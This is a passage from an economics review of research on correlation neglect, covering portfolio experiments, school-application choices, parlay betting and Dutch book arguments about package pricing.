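Ellis and Piccione's proof also requires preferences over lotteries whose prizes are whole packages, which portfolio experiments rarely measure. The proof depends on Independence, which has no meaning without such lotteries. If people rank only packages, anyone who fits the theory still satisfies suitably adapted axioms, but someone who satisfies those axioms may not fit the theory. Ellis and Piccione leave open what additional axioms would guarantee that they do.

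The most important omission is people who know that they do not understand how the assets are related. Suppose someone prefers a sure 100 to the Celsius and Fahrenheit bets together. *Correlation Concern* adds a second choice between a single bet and a combination. The single bet wins 100 if the high is below 30 degrees Celsius and loses 100 otherwise. The combination is to hold the Celsius bet, which pays 100 if the high is below 30 degrees Celsius, and sell the Fahrenheit bet, which means paying out 100 if the high is at least 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The two options are equivalent, but anyone who thinks that both bets might pay, or neither, expects the combination to break even in those cases. If they are risk-averse and have a single set of beliefs, they must prefer the combination. A cautious person who avoids anything that depends on the temperature conversion would take the sure 100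 in the first choice and the single bet in the second, and no single set of beliefs can explain both decisions.

Ellis and Piccione trace the problem to Independence. Suppose a person finds two packages equally good. If the scales match, as they really do, the first package wins or loses 2 and the second pays nothing for certain. If the scales were completely out of step, the packages would swap payoffs. A coin toss between the packages gives an even chance of the safe one in either case. Someone unsure how the scales are related might well prefer the toss to either package, but Independence requires them to be indifferent. *Correlation Concern*, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025, weakens that axiom to allow for such caution.

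## What people notice about co-movement and when they use it

Ellis and Piccione's theory describes people's choices but does not specify what causes them. Someone who holds two assets that fall together may not have noticed that they do. They may have noticed but not used the information when choosing, like Kallir and Sonsino's subjects, who changed their forecasts but not their allocations. Or they may judge co-movement by some other sign that only sometimes agrees with the correlation. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by varying how they present the returns, and by asking people what they believe as well as what they want to buy.

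### Reading a table or drawing returns

Laudenbach, Ungeheuer and Weber (2023), in *How to alleviate correlation neglect in investment decisions*, compared two ways of presenting the same assets. Some people read the probability of each combination of returns, and others drew returns from the joint distribution, one pair at a time. Those who read the probabilities ignored the correlation when they divided their money, while those who drew samples responded to it in the predicted direction. The article covers one experiment with students and one with private investors. The figures used here come from the earlier working paper, *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect* (Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, 2019), which includes a third experiment.

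Each participant divided €10,000 between two assets, twice. Asset 1 returned 5 per cent on average. Asset 2's possible returns were each one percentage point lower, so the only reason to hold it was to reduce risk. The correlation between the assets was −0.6 in one decision and 0.6 in the other, while the chances of each asset's returns stayed the same. In the first two experiments, asset 1 returned −25, −5, 15 or 35 per cent, with chances of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.

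For comparison, an investor whose utility is −1/w², where w is final wealth, has a degree of risk aversion in the range that surveys often find. If the €10,000 is all they have, they should put about 44 per cent in asset 2 when the correlation is −0.6 and about 25 per cent when it is 0.6. If they neglect the correlation, they will put about 41 per cent in asset 2 in both cases.

One group of participants saw a single table with the chance of every pair of returns. A second group clicked through 60 pairs of returns, shown as numbers, that a computer drew from a representative set of 100. A third group did the same with bar charts instead of numbers. The next table gives the average percentage that each group put in asset 2.

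| Participants | Presentation | Correlation −0.6 | Correlation 0.6 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 students | Table | 31.0 | 33.1 | −2.1 |
| | Sampled numbers | 36.6 | 29.2 | 7.4 |
| | Sampled bars | 42.9 | 32.3 | 10.6 |
| 446 private investors | Table | 29.7 | 27.8 | 1.9 |
| | Sampled numbers | 32.9 | 26.2 | 6.7 |
| | Sampled bars | 38.3 | 23.5 | 14.9 |
| 303 students, continuous returns | Table | 44.9 | 43.2 | 1.6 |
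| | Sampled numbers | 38.5 | 37.8 | 0.6 |
| | Sampled bars | 45.3 | 37.3 | 8.1 |

(The last column uses unrounded shares.)

Groups that saw bars changed their allocations significantly in all three experiments, while no group that read a table did. The private investors who saw bars chose shares fairly close to those of the investor with utility −1/w². Groups that saw sampled numbers changed their allocations significantly in the first two experiments but not in the third, where returns followed a bell curve and could take any value. The advantage of bars over the table was also weaker in the third experiment, and significant only at the 10 per cent level.

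Investing experience did not make up for a lack of sampling. The private investors were 51 years old on average, and 92 per cent of them owned shares or share funds, yet those who read the table did no better than the students. Extra time does not explain the advantage of sampling either. In the first experiment, students spent about 108 seconds on the samples and 75 on the table, but those who went through the samples quickly responded at least as strongly as the slower ones.

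These results limit what we can conclude from the older experiments. Eyster and Weizsäcker's evidence, for example, comes from people who had read about the correlation but had not watched the returns. Diao and Rieskamp's students had watched the returns, and their portfolios did respond to the correlation.

### Seeing the correlation without using it

After each decision, Weber and colleagues asked participants whether the two assets moved together or in opposite directions. In the first experiment, when the correlation was 0.6, only 21 of the 98 students who read the table said the assets moved together. Among those who sampled, 68 of the 96 who saw numbers and 57 of the 92 who saw bars said so.

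In the third experiment, 63 of 110 readers (57 per cent) recognised that the assets moved together, as did 57 per cent of participants who sampled numbers and 56 per cent of those who sampled bars. Although the three groups noticed the correlation at about the same rate, only the group that saw bars changed its portfolios significantly.

Even the people who used co-movement did not work out how it affected their portfolio as a whole. Weber and colleagues asked participants how likely their portfolio was to lose money. Among the students who saw bars in the first experiment, the true chance was 20 per cent when the correlation was negative and 44 per cent when it was positive, but their average estimate was 28 per cent in both cases. The private investors made the same mistake.

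These participants may never have thought about the totals when they divided their money. Weber and colleagues suggest that they reasoned one case at a time that asset 2 usually rises when asset 1 falls, so it is worth holding more of asset 2. That reasoning requires no estimate of the portfolio's risk, and it depends heavily on how often the assets move in opposite directions.

### Counting the years that agree

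Ungeheuer and Weber (2021), in *The Perception of Dependence, Investment Decisions, and Stock Prices*, found that people respond more to how often two shares move in the same direction than to their correlation. These can differ because correlation also depends on the size of each movement. One crash that hits both shares can make their correlation positive even if they move in opposite directions in most years.

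The next table shows two versions of a pair of stocks, with the probabilities and correlations from an experiment in Ungeheuer and Weber (2017), a draft with the same title. Stock 1 is the same in both versions. Stock 2 has the same four returns with the same probabilities in both versions, but they occur in different years.

| Chance | Stock 1 | Stock 2, version A | Stock 2, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
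| 5% | −32 | 41 | −33 |
| 45% | −5 | −6 | 14 |
| 45% | 15 | 14 | −6 |
| 5% | 42 | −33 | 41 |
| Years with the same sign | | 90% | 10% |
| Correlation with stock 1 | | −0.21 | 0.21 |

In version A, a portfolio split equally between the two stocks never loses more than 5.5 per cent. In version B, the same portfolio earns 4.5 per cent in nine years out of ten but loses 32.5 per cent in one year in twenty. Stock 2 is therefore a better hedge in version A for a typical risk-averse investor. Ungeheuer and Weber calculate that an investor with moderate risk aversion should put about €4,000 of €10,000 in stock 2 in version A and about €3,200 in version B. Someone who neglects correlation would invest the same amount in stock 2 in both versions.

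The 107 participants saw 100 years of returns and prices for each version, in blocks of ten years, and then chose how to invest. Of the participants, 86 could not reliably say how the shares moved together in extreme years. These 86 put €3,154 in stock 2 in version A and €4,077 in version B, so they diversified more where diversification protected them less. Their error is in the same direction as correlation neglect but larger, because they mistook a positive correlation for a negative one.

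The other 21 participants understood the extreme years but also put more in stock 2 in version B, so misunderstanding is not the whole explanation. They may have cared more about a steady result in most years than about the rare crash, a preference that standard utility functions do not produce.

Ungeheuer and Weber's other experiments fit the idea that people count how often two stocks move together. When the correlation and this count rose together, 127 participants cut their average holding of stock 2 from €4,112 at a correlation of −0.6 to €3,186 at 0.6. Another 94 participants saw two versions with a correlation of zero, but the stocks' returns had the same sign in 90 per cent of years in one and 10 per cent in the other. The 78 who did not understand the extreme years held €3,619 in the 90 per cent version and €4,179 in the 10 per cent version. People who neglected correlation, or who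 attended to the correlation coefficient, would have held the same amount in both.

People estimate only roughly how often stocks move together. Participants in the experiment with versions A and B were asked how often stock 2 would rise when stock 1 rose. Their average answer was 71 per cent for version A, where the truth was 90, and 40 per cent for version B, where it was 10. The effect of co-movement on choices also depends on how the information is displayed. In a fourth experiment with the same two versions, people who saw only returns behaved like the earlier participants and diversified more in version B. Among those who saw only price charts the effect was small, and the 15 who understood the extreme years diversified more in version A instead. Ungeheuer and Weber suggest that a crash may look worse on a chart than as a number.

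The same explanation could account for the success of sampling. In the first two experiments of Weber and colleagues, the assets' returns had the same sign 20 per cent of the time when the correlation was −0.6 and 80 per cent of the time when it was 0.6. People who only counted how often the signs matched would have moved their money in the right direction. In the third experiment, that count differed much less between the two conditions, and so did people's portfolios. Sampling may therefore help only when the relationship between assets' returns is similar in ordinary and extreme years. With assets like those in version B, it could encourage people to take on more crash risk.

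Ungeheuer and Weber also looked for evidence of counting in American share prices from 1963 to 2015. They sorted shares by how often their returns had the same sign as those of the S&P 500 index. The fifth that matched the index most often earned 4.28 per cent a year more than the fifth that matched it least often. This is consistent with investors avoiding shares that usually move with the market and so demanding a higher return for holding them. In the 2017 draft the difference was 2.76 per cent, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. We also cannot tell from prices what investors noticed, and the laboratory evidence for counting is much more direct.

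### Why people miss what they could work out

The best evidence on why people overlook a correlation comes from a task without gambles. Enke and Zimmermann asked people to estimate an unknown number and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent, unbiased signal about the number. One group saw all four signals. The other group saw computer A's signal and three averages, each combining A's signal with one other computer's.

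In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These messages contain the same information, since anyone can double 10.5 and subtract 12 to recover the 9. But a person who simply averages the four messages gets about 9.88, because this gives computer A a weight of 62.5 per cent instead of 25.

Enke and Zimmermann measure neglect by where a person's estimate falls between these two answers:

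estimate = χ × (average of the messages) + (1 − χ) × (correct answer)

A χ of 0 is correct and a χ of 1 is full neglect, the reverse of Ellis and Piccione's mixture, where χ is the weight on the truth. In the example, an estimate of 9.2 gives a χ of 0.68. On average, people who saw the correlated messages treated them partly as independent and so relied too much on computer A. Moderately higher stakes made people take longer but had little if any effect on their estimates. The neglect essentially disappeared in a simpler version with only two messages.

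Most people were close to either fully correct or fully naive, rather than near the average, and those with better cognitive skills were more often correct. But Enke and Zimmermann found that lack of skill was not the main reason for the neglect. When they increased the number of messages but kept the necessary calculations the same, neglect rose significantly. When they instead drew attention to the correlation by giving the same people both the correlated and the uncorrelated messages, without changing the calculations, the vast majority answered correctly. These people could already do the arithmetic but had not noticed that the problem called for it.

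Part of this applies to gambles. The students who read a table in Weber and colleagues' first experiment had every number they needed to see that the assets moved together, but most of them didn't see it. A bar chart with two returns side by side may work much like Enke and Zimmermann's comparison, since it makes the relation between the assets hard to miss. Sampling also replaces one complicated table with 60 simple pictures.

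Making the problem small removed double-counting, but it does not remove correlation neglect in choices between gambles. Most of Eyster and Weizsäcker's students ignored covariance even with only two assets and four states. Seeing both a correlated and an independent version of each problem did not correct this, although the two versions used different assets, which made the connection harder to spot.

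In Enke and Zimmermann's task, a person who notices that three messages repeat the same signal knows to aim for the average of the four original signals. But an investor who notices that two assets fall together must still decide how much less of one to hold, which depends on how much risk they are willing to bear. Enke and Zimmermann also study only positive correlation, where overlap makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Their experiments therefore include nothing like a hedge, which people who ignore correlation in a portfolio often give up.

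### When beliefs and choices part

People do sometimes use what they know about correlation. Radoc, Sugden and Turocy (2019), in *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions*, tested one particular route to neglect, which they took from Gilboa and Schmeidler's case-based decision theory. According to that theory, a person facing a new problem values an act a by

U(a) = sum of s × u(r)

over the occasions on which they chose that act before. Here r is the result on each occasion, u is its utility and s is how similar that occasion seems to the present one. The person uses no states and no probabilities. Results from other acts do not enter the sum, so the person never uses any information about correlation.

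Suppose one lottery wins either 70 or 30 per cent of the time, with both rates equally likely, and a second lottery has the other rate. Before seeing any results, a person should give the first lottery a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the second lottery then wins once, that chance should fall to 42 per cent. A case-based reasoner will never lower it, because they either ignore the second lottery's win or, if the lotteries seem alike, count it in favour of the first.

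Radoc and colleagues had participants value a lottery after seeing results from that lottery and another one. The participants knew whether the lotteries' payoffs were independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. They did not show the correlation neglect that case-based reasoning would produce.

This does not contradict the portfolio experiments, because participants were valuing one lottery and the other served only as evidence about its chances. That makes the task closer to Enke and Zimmermann's than to choosing a package. When the correlation was negative, participants' stated chances of winning were consistent with correct reasoning from the evidence, but the prices they put on the lottery were not.

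Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), in *Model Uncertainty*, found a similar gap and showed that complexity can widen it. Participants estimated the values of fictitious companies without knowing which of two formulas gave the true values. A signal that was right 65 per cent of the time pointed to one of the formulas. If that formula gives 80 and the other gives 40, the best estimate is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 40 = 66, but someone who ignores the uncertainty would answer 80.

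Some participants saw the results of both formulas, and others had to calculate them. The main analysis covers the 230 people who had solved both practice calculations, so all of them could do the work. Those who saw the results ignored the uncertainty completely in 59 per cent of their estimates, compared with 80 per cent for those who had to calculate. Yet when Musolff and Zimmermann asked how likely the favoured formula was to be right, the two groups' average answers were 68 and 71 per cent, which did not differ significantly and were both close to the correct 65. In two further experiments people bid for the companies instead of estimating their value, and complexity had the same effect on their bids.

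People who had to calculate looked at the favoured formula for over five times as long as people who didn't, but at the other formula for only about twice as long. They were also more confident that their estimates were close to the best possible, including when they could bet money on it. A person's confidence therefore doesn't reliably show whether they have left something out.

Musolff and Zimmermann's participants were unsure which formula was right, and nothing in their task depended on how two gambles move together. Complexity is also not the only cause of a gap between what people recognise and what they choose, since readers in Weber and colleagues' third experiment recognised the correlation and still left their portfolios almost unchanged. But together these experiments are a problem for Ellis and Piccione's method, which infers a person's beliefs about correlation from their choices,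 because someone can choose as if two assets were independent and, a minute later, correctly say that they move together. Telling such a person the correlation would give them no new information, but showing them the returns in a different form might change what they do.

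## School applications and multi-leg sports bets

A student who applies to several schools and a gambler who bets on several results both choose a bundle of uncertain prospects, but neither bundle is worth the sum of its parts. A list of applications is worth the best place it secures, so it succeeds if any one school admits the student. A parlay, a single bet on several outcomes, pays only if all of them happen. Correlation therefore changes the average value of these bundles as well as their risk, and even a risk-neutral person who neglects it will misvalue them, as buyers of sliced debt can. When outcomes tend to occur together, such a person overvalues a list of applications and undervalues a parlay.

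### When one rejection makes the next more likely

In Ghana, Kenya and the United Kingdom, students commit to a short list of schools or courses before they know the exam results that will decide their admission. Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2024), in *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, ran three paid experiments based on this kind of choice. The figures below come from the April 2023 working paper.

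Participants could apply to two of three imaginary colleges, in order of preference. College A paid $10 to anyone it admitted, B paid $5 and C paid $2.50. Each college admitted applicants whose test score, a random whole number from 0 to 99, reached its minimum. In some scenarios all three colleges used the same score, and in others each used its own independent score.

Suppose all three schools use the same score, with minimums of 50 for A, 45 for B and 0 for C. A rejects scores from 0 to 49, and B admits only the top five of those fifty scores. The applicant's chance of getting into B is 55 per cent overall but only 10 per cent if A rejects them. Applying to A and B pays $10 half the time, $5 in 5 per cent of cases and nothing in 45 per cent, an average of $5.25. Applying to A and C pays $10 or $2.50 with equal chances, an average of $6.25, and is less risky.

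Someone who neglects the correlation thinks B still offers a 55 per cent chance after A's rejection. They expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 5, or about $6.38, from A and B. If they care only about the average payoff, they choose that list and give up a dollar.

In the matching scenario, the scores are independent and B's minimum is 90. B now admits 10 per cent of applicants whatever A decides, so each list offers the same payoffs with the same chances as before. As in Eyster and Weizsäcker's twinned problems, anyone who cares only about payoffs and their chances should choose the same list both times.

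Economic theory used to have trouble explaining why anyone applies to a safety school, one that is almost certain to admit them. In *Simultaneous Search*, Chade and Smith advise applicants to take risks instead, unless their chances at different schools are positively correlated. Ali and Shorrer (2025) study the correlated case in *Hedging When Applying* and find that the best list includes both safeties and ambitious choices. Shorrer explains why in the American Economic Association's *Diversifying college applications* (2026). The second school matters only if the first one rejects the applicant, so the applicant should choose it as if that had already happened. A rejection suggests that the applicant's chances at every other school are lower too, which makes a safety more valuable. Having a safety also lets the applicant aim higher with the first choice.

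An applicant who neglects correlation overlooks that rejection by one school makes rejection by others more likely. Rees-Jones and colleagues prove that such an applicant never undervalues a list ordered by their true preferences, and is at least as likely as a fully informed applicant to end up with no place. In the worst case, an applicant who neglects correlation and can list k schools gets only about 1/k of the utility of the best list. This happens when they fill the list with equally selective schools, so that one rejection implies all the others.

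### How much worse the applications became

In the first experiment, 165 students at Penn State University went through nine matched pairs of scenarios, and one randomly chosen decision counted for payment. The table shows four of the pairs and the average over all nine.

| Minimums for A, B, C with one score | Minimums with separate scores | Average payoff of A and B | Average payoff of A and C | Chose A and B, one score | Chose A and B, separate scores |
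|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 45, 0 | 50, 90, 0 | $5.25 | $6.25 | 48.5% | 10.9% |
| 50, 20, 0 | 50, 40, 0 | $6.50 | $6.25 | 74.6% | 49.7% |
| 50, 55, 0 | 50, 100, 0 | $5.00 | $6.25 | 26.7% | 7.9% |
| 80, 60, 40 | 80, 75, 50 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| All nine pairs | | | | 43.5% | 23.4% |

In the third row, B requires a higher score than A and both schools use the same score, so B can never admit a student whom A has rejected. More than a quarter of the students still used their second application on B.

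On average, a common score raised the share of students who chose the two best-paying colleges by 20 percentage points. In 21 per cent of the pairs, a student applied to A and B with a common score and to A and C with separate scores, and in 3 per cent the student did the reverse. The students also chose directly between the lotteries that the two lists produce, with every probability written out, and chose the lottery from A and C 87 per cent of the time. Their applications matched these choices in 67 per cent of cases with separate scores and 44 per cent with a common score.

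Nearly all of the students could have neglected the correlation and still split almost evenly in the first row, because the two lists look almost equally good to someone who neglects it, at $6.38 and $6.25.

The third experiment estimated the degree of neglect directly. Online, 165 people each made 20 choices between the two lists, with randomly generated minimums. A risk-neutral person who understood the scenarios would have chosen A and B 22 percentage points less often with a common score than with separate ones, but the participants chose it only 3 points less often. Rees-Jones and colleagues found that chances calculated by assuming independence predicted the choices under a common score well, and that adding the correct chances did not significantly improve the prediction. On Enke and Zimmermann's scale, where 0 is correct and 1 is full neglect, the estimate is 1.0 with a standard error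 of 0.1. This estimate describes an average participant, so it doesn't show that everyone neglected the correlation completely.

These participants had to answer a question about how the scores worked before they could continue, so they knew when a single score decided every outcome. Rees-Jones and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "correlation neglect" whether a person fails to see the correlation or sees it but fails to ask what a rejection would imply. The test question suggests that the second failure was more common here.

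### Rival explanations and attempts to help

A student might avoid B for a reason unrelated to correlation. In five of the nine scenarios with separate scores, B pays less than A but requires a higher score, so it looks like a foolish choice. Rees-Jones and colleagues point out that the effect also appears in the other four scenarios, but their figures imply that it averages 14 percentage points there, against 25 in the five where B looks foolish. The scenarios differ in other ways too, but an aversion to choices that look foolish could account for part of the 20-point average.

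Rees-Jones and colleagues also consider the opposite error of assuming that admissions are always correlated. Someone who made this error would find B equally useless in both versions of the third row, but the students' choices differed between the two. A taste for varying one's choices would produce similar numbers of switches in both directions, but switches in one direction were seven times as common. Theories in which people attend more or less to a feature when its values are spread widely don't fit either, because the spread of the minimums was larger with separate scores in some scenarios and smaller or unchanged in others.

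The link with Enke and Zimmermann's task provides weaker support. Students who double-counted information in that task were more likely to make the predicted switch. But about 40 per cent of the students had results below 0 or above 1, which have no meaning on the scale, and Rees-Jones and colleagues had not planned in advance to exclude them. The association is weaker when those students are included.

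The second experiment tested ways to improve the applications, with 1,999 people who each faced one scenario. Without help, 37 per cent applied to A and B under a common score, and 21 per cent did under separate scores. Four of the five aids barely changed the 37 per cent figure: an explanation of which scores led where, extra practice, choosing one college at a time, and a screen that showed people their list's chances before they confirmed it. After seeing those chances, 89 per cent kept their list. Students in the first experiment had rejected the same odds when they saw a better lottery beside them, but this screen showed only the odds of the list people had chosen.

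The fifth aid copied advice from the British university admissions service. It told people to use the second choice as a backup that matters only if their score is too low for the first choice and high enough for the second. The share applying to A and B fell to 28 per cent, which closed a little over half of the gap. Rees-Jones and colleagues note that this text only tells people what to do, so it may have improved their choices without improving their understanding.

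### Real applications

Many real applicants submit lists that resemble the worst ones in the laboratory. Rees-Jones and colleagues cite a British review in which 42 per cent of those who applied before getting their results named an insurance choice at least as demanding as their first choice. Among the top 5 per cent of students in Kenya, 36 per cent listed a second school more selective than their first.

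Correlation neglect is only one possible reason applicants leave out safety options. *Information Frictions and Application Mistakes*, a study of college applications in Chile, finds that some students do so because they overestimate their chances of admission. They can make this mistake about individual programmes without misjudging how admissions are related. Other applicants may care so little for the safer school that leaving it out is reasonable, and admissions records do not show how much they would value each place.

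These mistakes matter because applicants usually cannot list every school they like. Rees-Jones and colleagues cite a survey of 70 school admissions reforms between 1999 and 2012, all but three of which produced a system with limited list lengths. Where schools use lotteries to choose among equally qualified applicants, Rees-Jones and colleagues suggest a separate lottery for each school to protect people who neglect correlation. But a single lottery may match students to schools more efficiently. Ali describes another drawback of independent admissions decisions. In follow-up work with Shorrer and Salvador Candelas, correlated admissions make colleges compete harder for applicants, and more applicants get into schools they prefer.

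### Bets that need every leg to win

Each outcome in a parlay is called a leg, and the odds of the legs multiply. Two bets that each pay 2 per unit staked pay 4 as a parlay. The sportsbook's profit margin compounds in the same way.

Whelan (2026), in *Compounding an Edge?*, reports that parlays accounted for 32 per cent of the money staked with New Jersey sportsbooks in 2025 and 65 per cent of the sportsbooks' profits. Bettors lost 19.2 per cent of what they staked on parlays and 4.9 per cent of what they staked on other bets. If each leg is independent and has an expected loss of 4.9 per cent, a four-leg parlay has an expected loss of 18 per cent and a five-leg parlay 22 per cent, so compounding alone could produce a loss of about 19 per cent.

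A risk-averse person who accepts these figures should not bet at all. But many bettors believe that they have found legs whose odds are too generous, and Whelan asks how many such legs they should combine. Suppose that each leg has an even chance and pays 2.02, so the bettor expects a profit of 1 per cent on it. For every length of parlay, the bettor picks the stake that gives the highest expected utility. Whelan shows that the benefit of the best stake is then roughly proportional to

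(average profit)² / (average of the squared profit)

with both measured per unit staked. The table applies this formula to legs of this kind.

| Legs | Chance of winning | Average profit per 100 staked | Benefit (single bet = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.01 | 132 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.03 | 126 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 4.06 | 104 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.10 | 78 |

Each added leg raises the average profit but halves the chance of winning, so the bettor can safely stake less. Two legs are best, and five are worse than one. A more cautious bettor stakes less on every parlay, which scales down the last column without changing the order. The size of the edge hardly affects the order either. A second leg is worth adding only if the legs' average chance of winning is at least 1/3, a third leg only if it is above about 0.525, and a fifth only if it is above about 0.70.

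Few real legs are that likely to win. A bet on whether a team will beat its predicted margin has about an even chance of winning. Among bets on a particular player to score a touchdown in professional American football, the 10 per cent with the shortest odds won only 45 per cent of the time. Yet by January 2024 the average American parlay had about five legs, according to data from a bet-tracking app. Whelan concludes that expected utility theory probably cannot explain the popularity of parlays, even for bettors who think they have an edge. The result assumes that bettors choose one parlay at a time and that their aversion to risking a given share of their wealth does not depend on how rich they are.

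Over-optimism is common among bettors. *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) found that frequent bettors on average expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they staked. Optimism can explain why people bet on sport at all, but it does not explain well why they choose five-leg bets, because Whelan's bettors already believe that the odds favour them.

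### Would neglect make parlays attractive?

Results of different games are roughly independent, so someone who neglects correlation correctly values a parlay across several games. The popularity of these parlays is therefore not evidence for or against correlation neglect.

In a same-game parlay, all the legs come from one game and often win together. Whelan's example is a quarterback throwing three touchdowns, which makes his team more likely to win by ten points. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) reports that basketball players' points, rebounds and assists, which bettors often combine, have a mild positive correlation.

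Suppose two legs from one game each have an even chance of winning, and both win 35 per cent of the time, which is a correlation of 0.4. Fair odds on the parlay pay 1/0.35, or 2.86 per unit staked. Someone who neglects the correlation thinks both legs win only 25 per cent of the time and values the bet at 0.25 × 2.86, or 0.71 per unit. They would turn down a fair bet because it seems to lose 29 per cent on average. If the sportsbook prices the correlation correctly, neglect lowers demand for such parlays.

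If the sportsbook ignored the correlation too, it would pay 4 units for every unit staked. A neglector would consider the bet fair, while a bettor who understood the correlation would expect 1.40 back per unit. *ParlayMarket* (2026) warns that a market maker who multiplies the prices of correlated legs will lose repeatedly to informed traders, because their trades don't correct the price. Sportsbooks long avoided the problem by refusing such bets. *Correlated Parlay Betting*, by Davis, Dawson and Krieger, found that in college football from 2005 to 2015, favourites who beat the predicted margin tended to do so in high-scoring games. It also found that many sportsbooks refused some or all same-game parlays. According to Whelan, sportsbooks now typically simulate the game to estimate the chance that all the legs win, and price the bundle as a whole.

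Correlation neglect would raise demand only for parlays whose legs win together less often than they would if they were independent. Suppose two legs each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, but both win only 15 per cent of the time. The fair decimal odds on the parlay are then 6.67. A bettor who neglects the correlation thinks both legs win 25 per cent of the time, and so values the parlay at 1.67 per unit staked.

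A bettor may also exaggerate a positive correlation. Someone who chooses legs to fit a story about how the game will go might think that both legs in the first example win together 45 per cent of the time, and would value the fair parlay at 1.29. This error is the opposite of correlation neglect, and it fits the growth of same-game parlays better. It is equally possible that bettors do not calculate at all. The psychologist Shane Kraus told Fortune (2025) that there is little research on why parlays appeal to people, and pointed to the freedom to choose the legs and to bet after a game has started.

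### Parlay prices on Kalshi

Kalshi is an American exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people often read a contract's price as the event's probability. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) compared the prices of 12,639 parlays with the product of their legs' prices at about the same moment. The legs of each parlay came from different games, and each leg had between 30 minutes and four hours left to run, a period in which the prices of single contracts match how often they win.

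The median parlay with two to four legs cost almost exactly the product. It cost 1.01 times the product with five legs, 1.07 times with eight, 1.22 times with ten and 1.31 times with eleven. The last figures come from small numbers of trades, and none of them includes the exchange's fees.

Correlation neglect cannot explain this premium. The legs are roughly independent, so someone who assumes independence has the right probability and should refuse to pay 1.31 times the product. Moshrefi suggests three possible causes but cannot distinguish between them with the data: a markup that works like a fee, a reserve against misjudging the joint probability, and demand from traders who want lottery-like payoffs.

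The parlays also won less often than their prices implied, with those priced at 30 cents winning about 24 per cent of the time. The premium on short parlays is too small to explain this shortfall. The trades come from only 15 days, so many parlays must have shared the same games, and a few surprising results could have lowered the win rate.

### Evidence that would identify neglect among bettors

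Researchers could usefully start by asking bettors for the chance that each leg wins and the chance that all of them win. Someone who gives two legs from the same game a 50 per cent chance each, and a 25 per cent chance of both winning, is treating them as independent. Asking about each leg would also separate correlation neglect from the over-optimism that Brown and colleagues found.

People's choices can differ from their stated beliefs, so an experiment should also ask them to choose between matched parlays, as Rees-Jones and colleagues did with colleges. If two legs from different games each have a 59 per cent chance of winning, both win about 35 per cent of the time, the same as the two correlated even chances above. At identical odds, a person who cares only about payoffs and their probabilities should be indifferent between the two parlays. A neglector should prefer the different-game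 parlay, and someone who exaggerates the correlation should prefer the single-game parlay.

Sportsbooks could run a larger test with their own records, if those included each parlay's legs and odds and an estimate of how often the legs win together. At a given sportsbook margin, bettors who neglect correlation would favour parlays whose legs rarely win together, because the odds look generous to them, and avoid parlays whose legs usually win together. The totals that New Jersey publishes cannot show this pattern, since they do not even separate same-game parlays from other parlays.

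## When valuing packages inconsistently is a mistake

Someone who sells a hedged pair of bets for less than its guaranteed payout is certain to lose money. Philosophers have long treated a sure loss as a sign of irrational beliefs or preferences. But a sensible person may value a package at more or less than the sum of its parts, so a package price that differs from that sum does not prove a mistake.

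### The argument from a certain loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability", according to Vineberg's *Dutch Book Arguments* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. Both argued that a person's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. One such rule is additivity, which means that if two events cannot both happen, the chance of one or the other is the sum of their chances.

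Suppose someone is 40 per cent confident that a coin will land heads and 40 per cent confident that it will land tails, although they know that it must land one way or the other. The argument against them has four steps:

1. Someone who is 40 per cent confident of an event should regard 40 as a fair price for a bet that pays 100 if it happens. This person would therefore sell a bet on heads for 40, and a bet on tails for 40.
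2. The fair price of two bets together is the sum of their separate fair prices, so they would sell both for 80.
3. One of the bets must win, so they pay out 100 and lose 20 whichever way the coin lands.
4. Beliefs that expose a person to a certain loss are irrational.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the rule in step 2 the package principle. The argument generalises, because for any beliefs that break the rules of probability, some set of bets guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If a person's prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss.

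### Why a package can be worth more than its parts

Risk-averse people have good reason to reject the package principle. The person with square-root utility and no other wealth, who knows that the coin is fair, values a bet that pays 100 on heads at 25, and the same bet on tails at 25. Together the bets guarantee 100, so the package is worth 100, twice the sum of the separate values.

If this person promised to sell either bet for 26, whatever else they held, a trader could buy both for 52 and collect 100. The narrow bracketer makes this mistake. The person can avoid it by letting each price depend on what they would have left. While they hold both bets, they should ask at least 56.25 for the first one they sell. Selling at that price would leave them with 56.25 or 156.25. The utilities of these amounts, 7.5 and 12.5, average 10, which is the utility of a sure 100. Once they have the 56.25,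 the remaining bet is worth 43.75 to them. The two prices add up to 100, so the trader gains nothing.

Frederic Schick raised the general objection in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986). The value of a bet can depend on what other bets a person holds, so someone who would accept any one of several bets need not accept them all. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, illustrates this with a traveller who has $2, needs $1 for the bus and would prefer a $6 cab. The traveller would risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, or take the same bet on five, but would not take both, because losing both would mean walking home. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz gives the example of someone who has bet heavily that she will buy no more bets today, and so has good reason to refuse even a fair one.

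Armendt replies by separating two claims that the package principle runs together. Applied to the coin bets, they are the two equalities in

V(heads bet) + V(tails bet) = V(both bets) = V(sure 100)

where V is the value to the person. The equality on the right holds for anyone who values the same thing consistently, because both bets together are a sure 100. The equality on the left is a further assumption about how values combine, and consistency alone does not support it. The next table gives the values for different people, all with square-root utility and no other wealth except the risk-neutral one.

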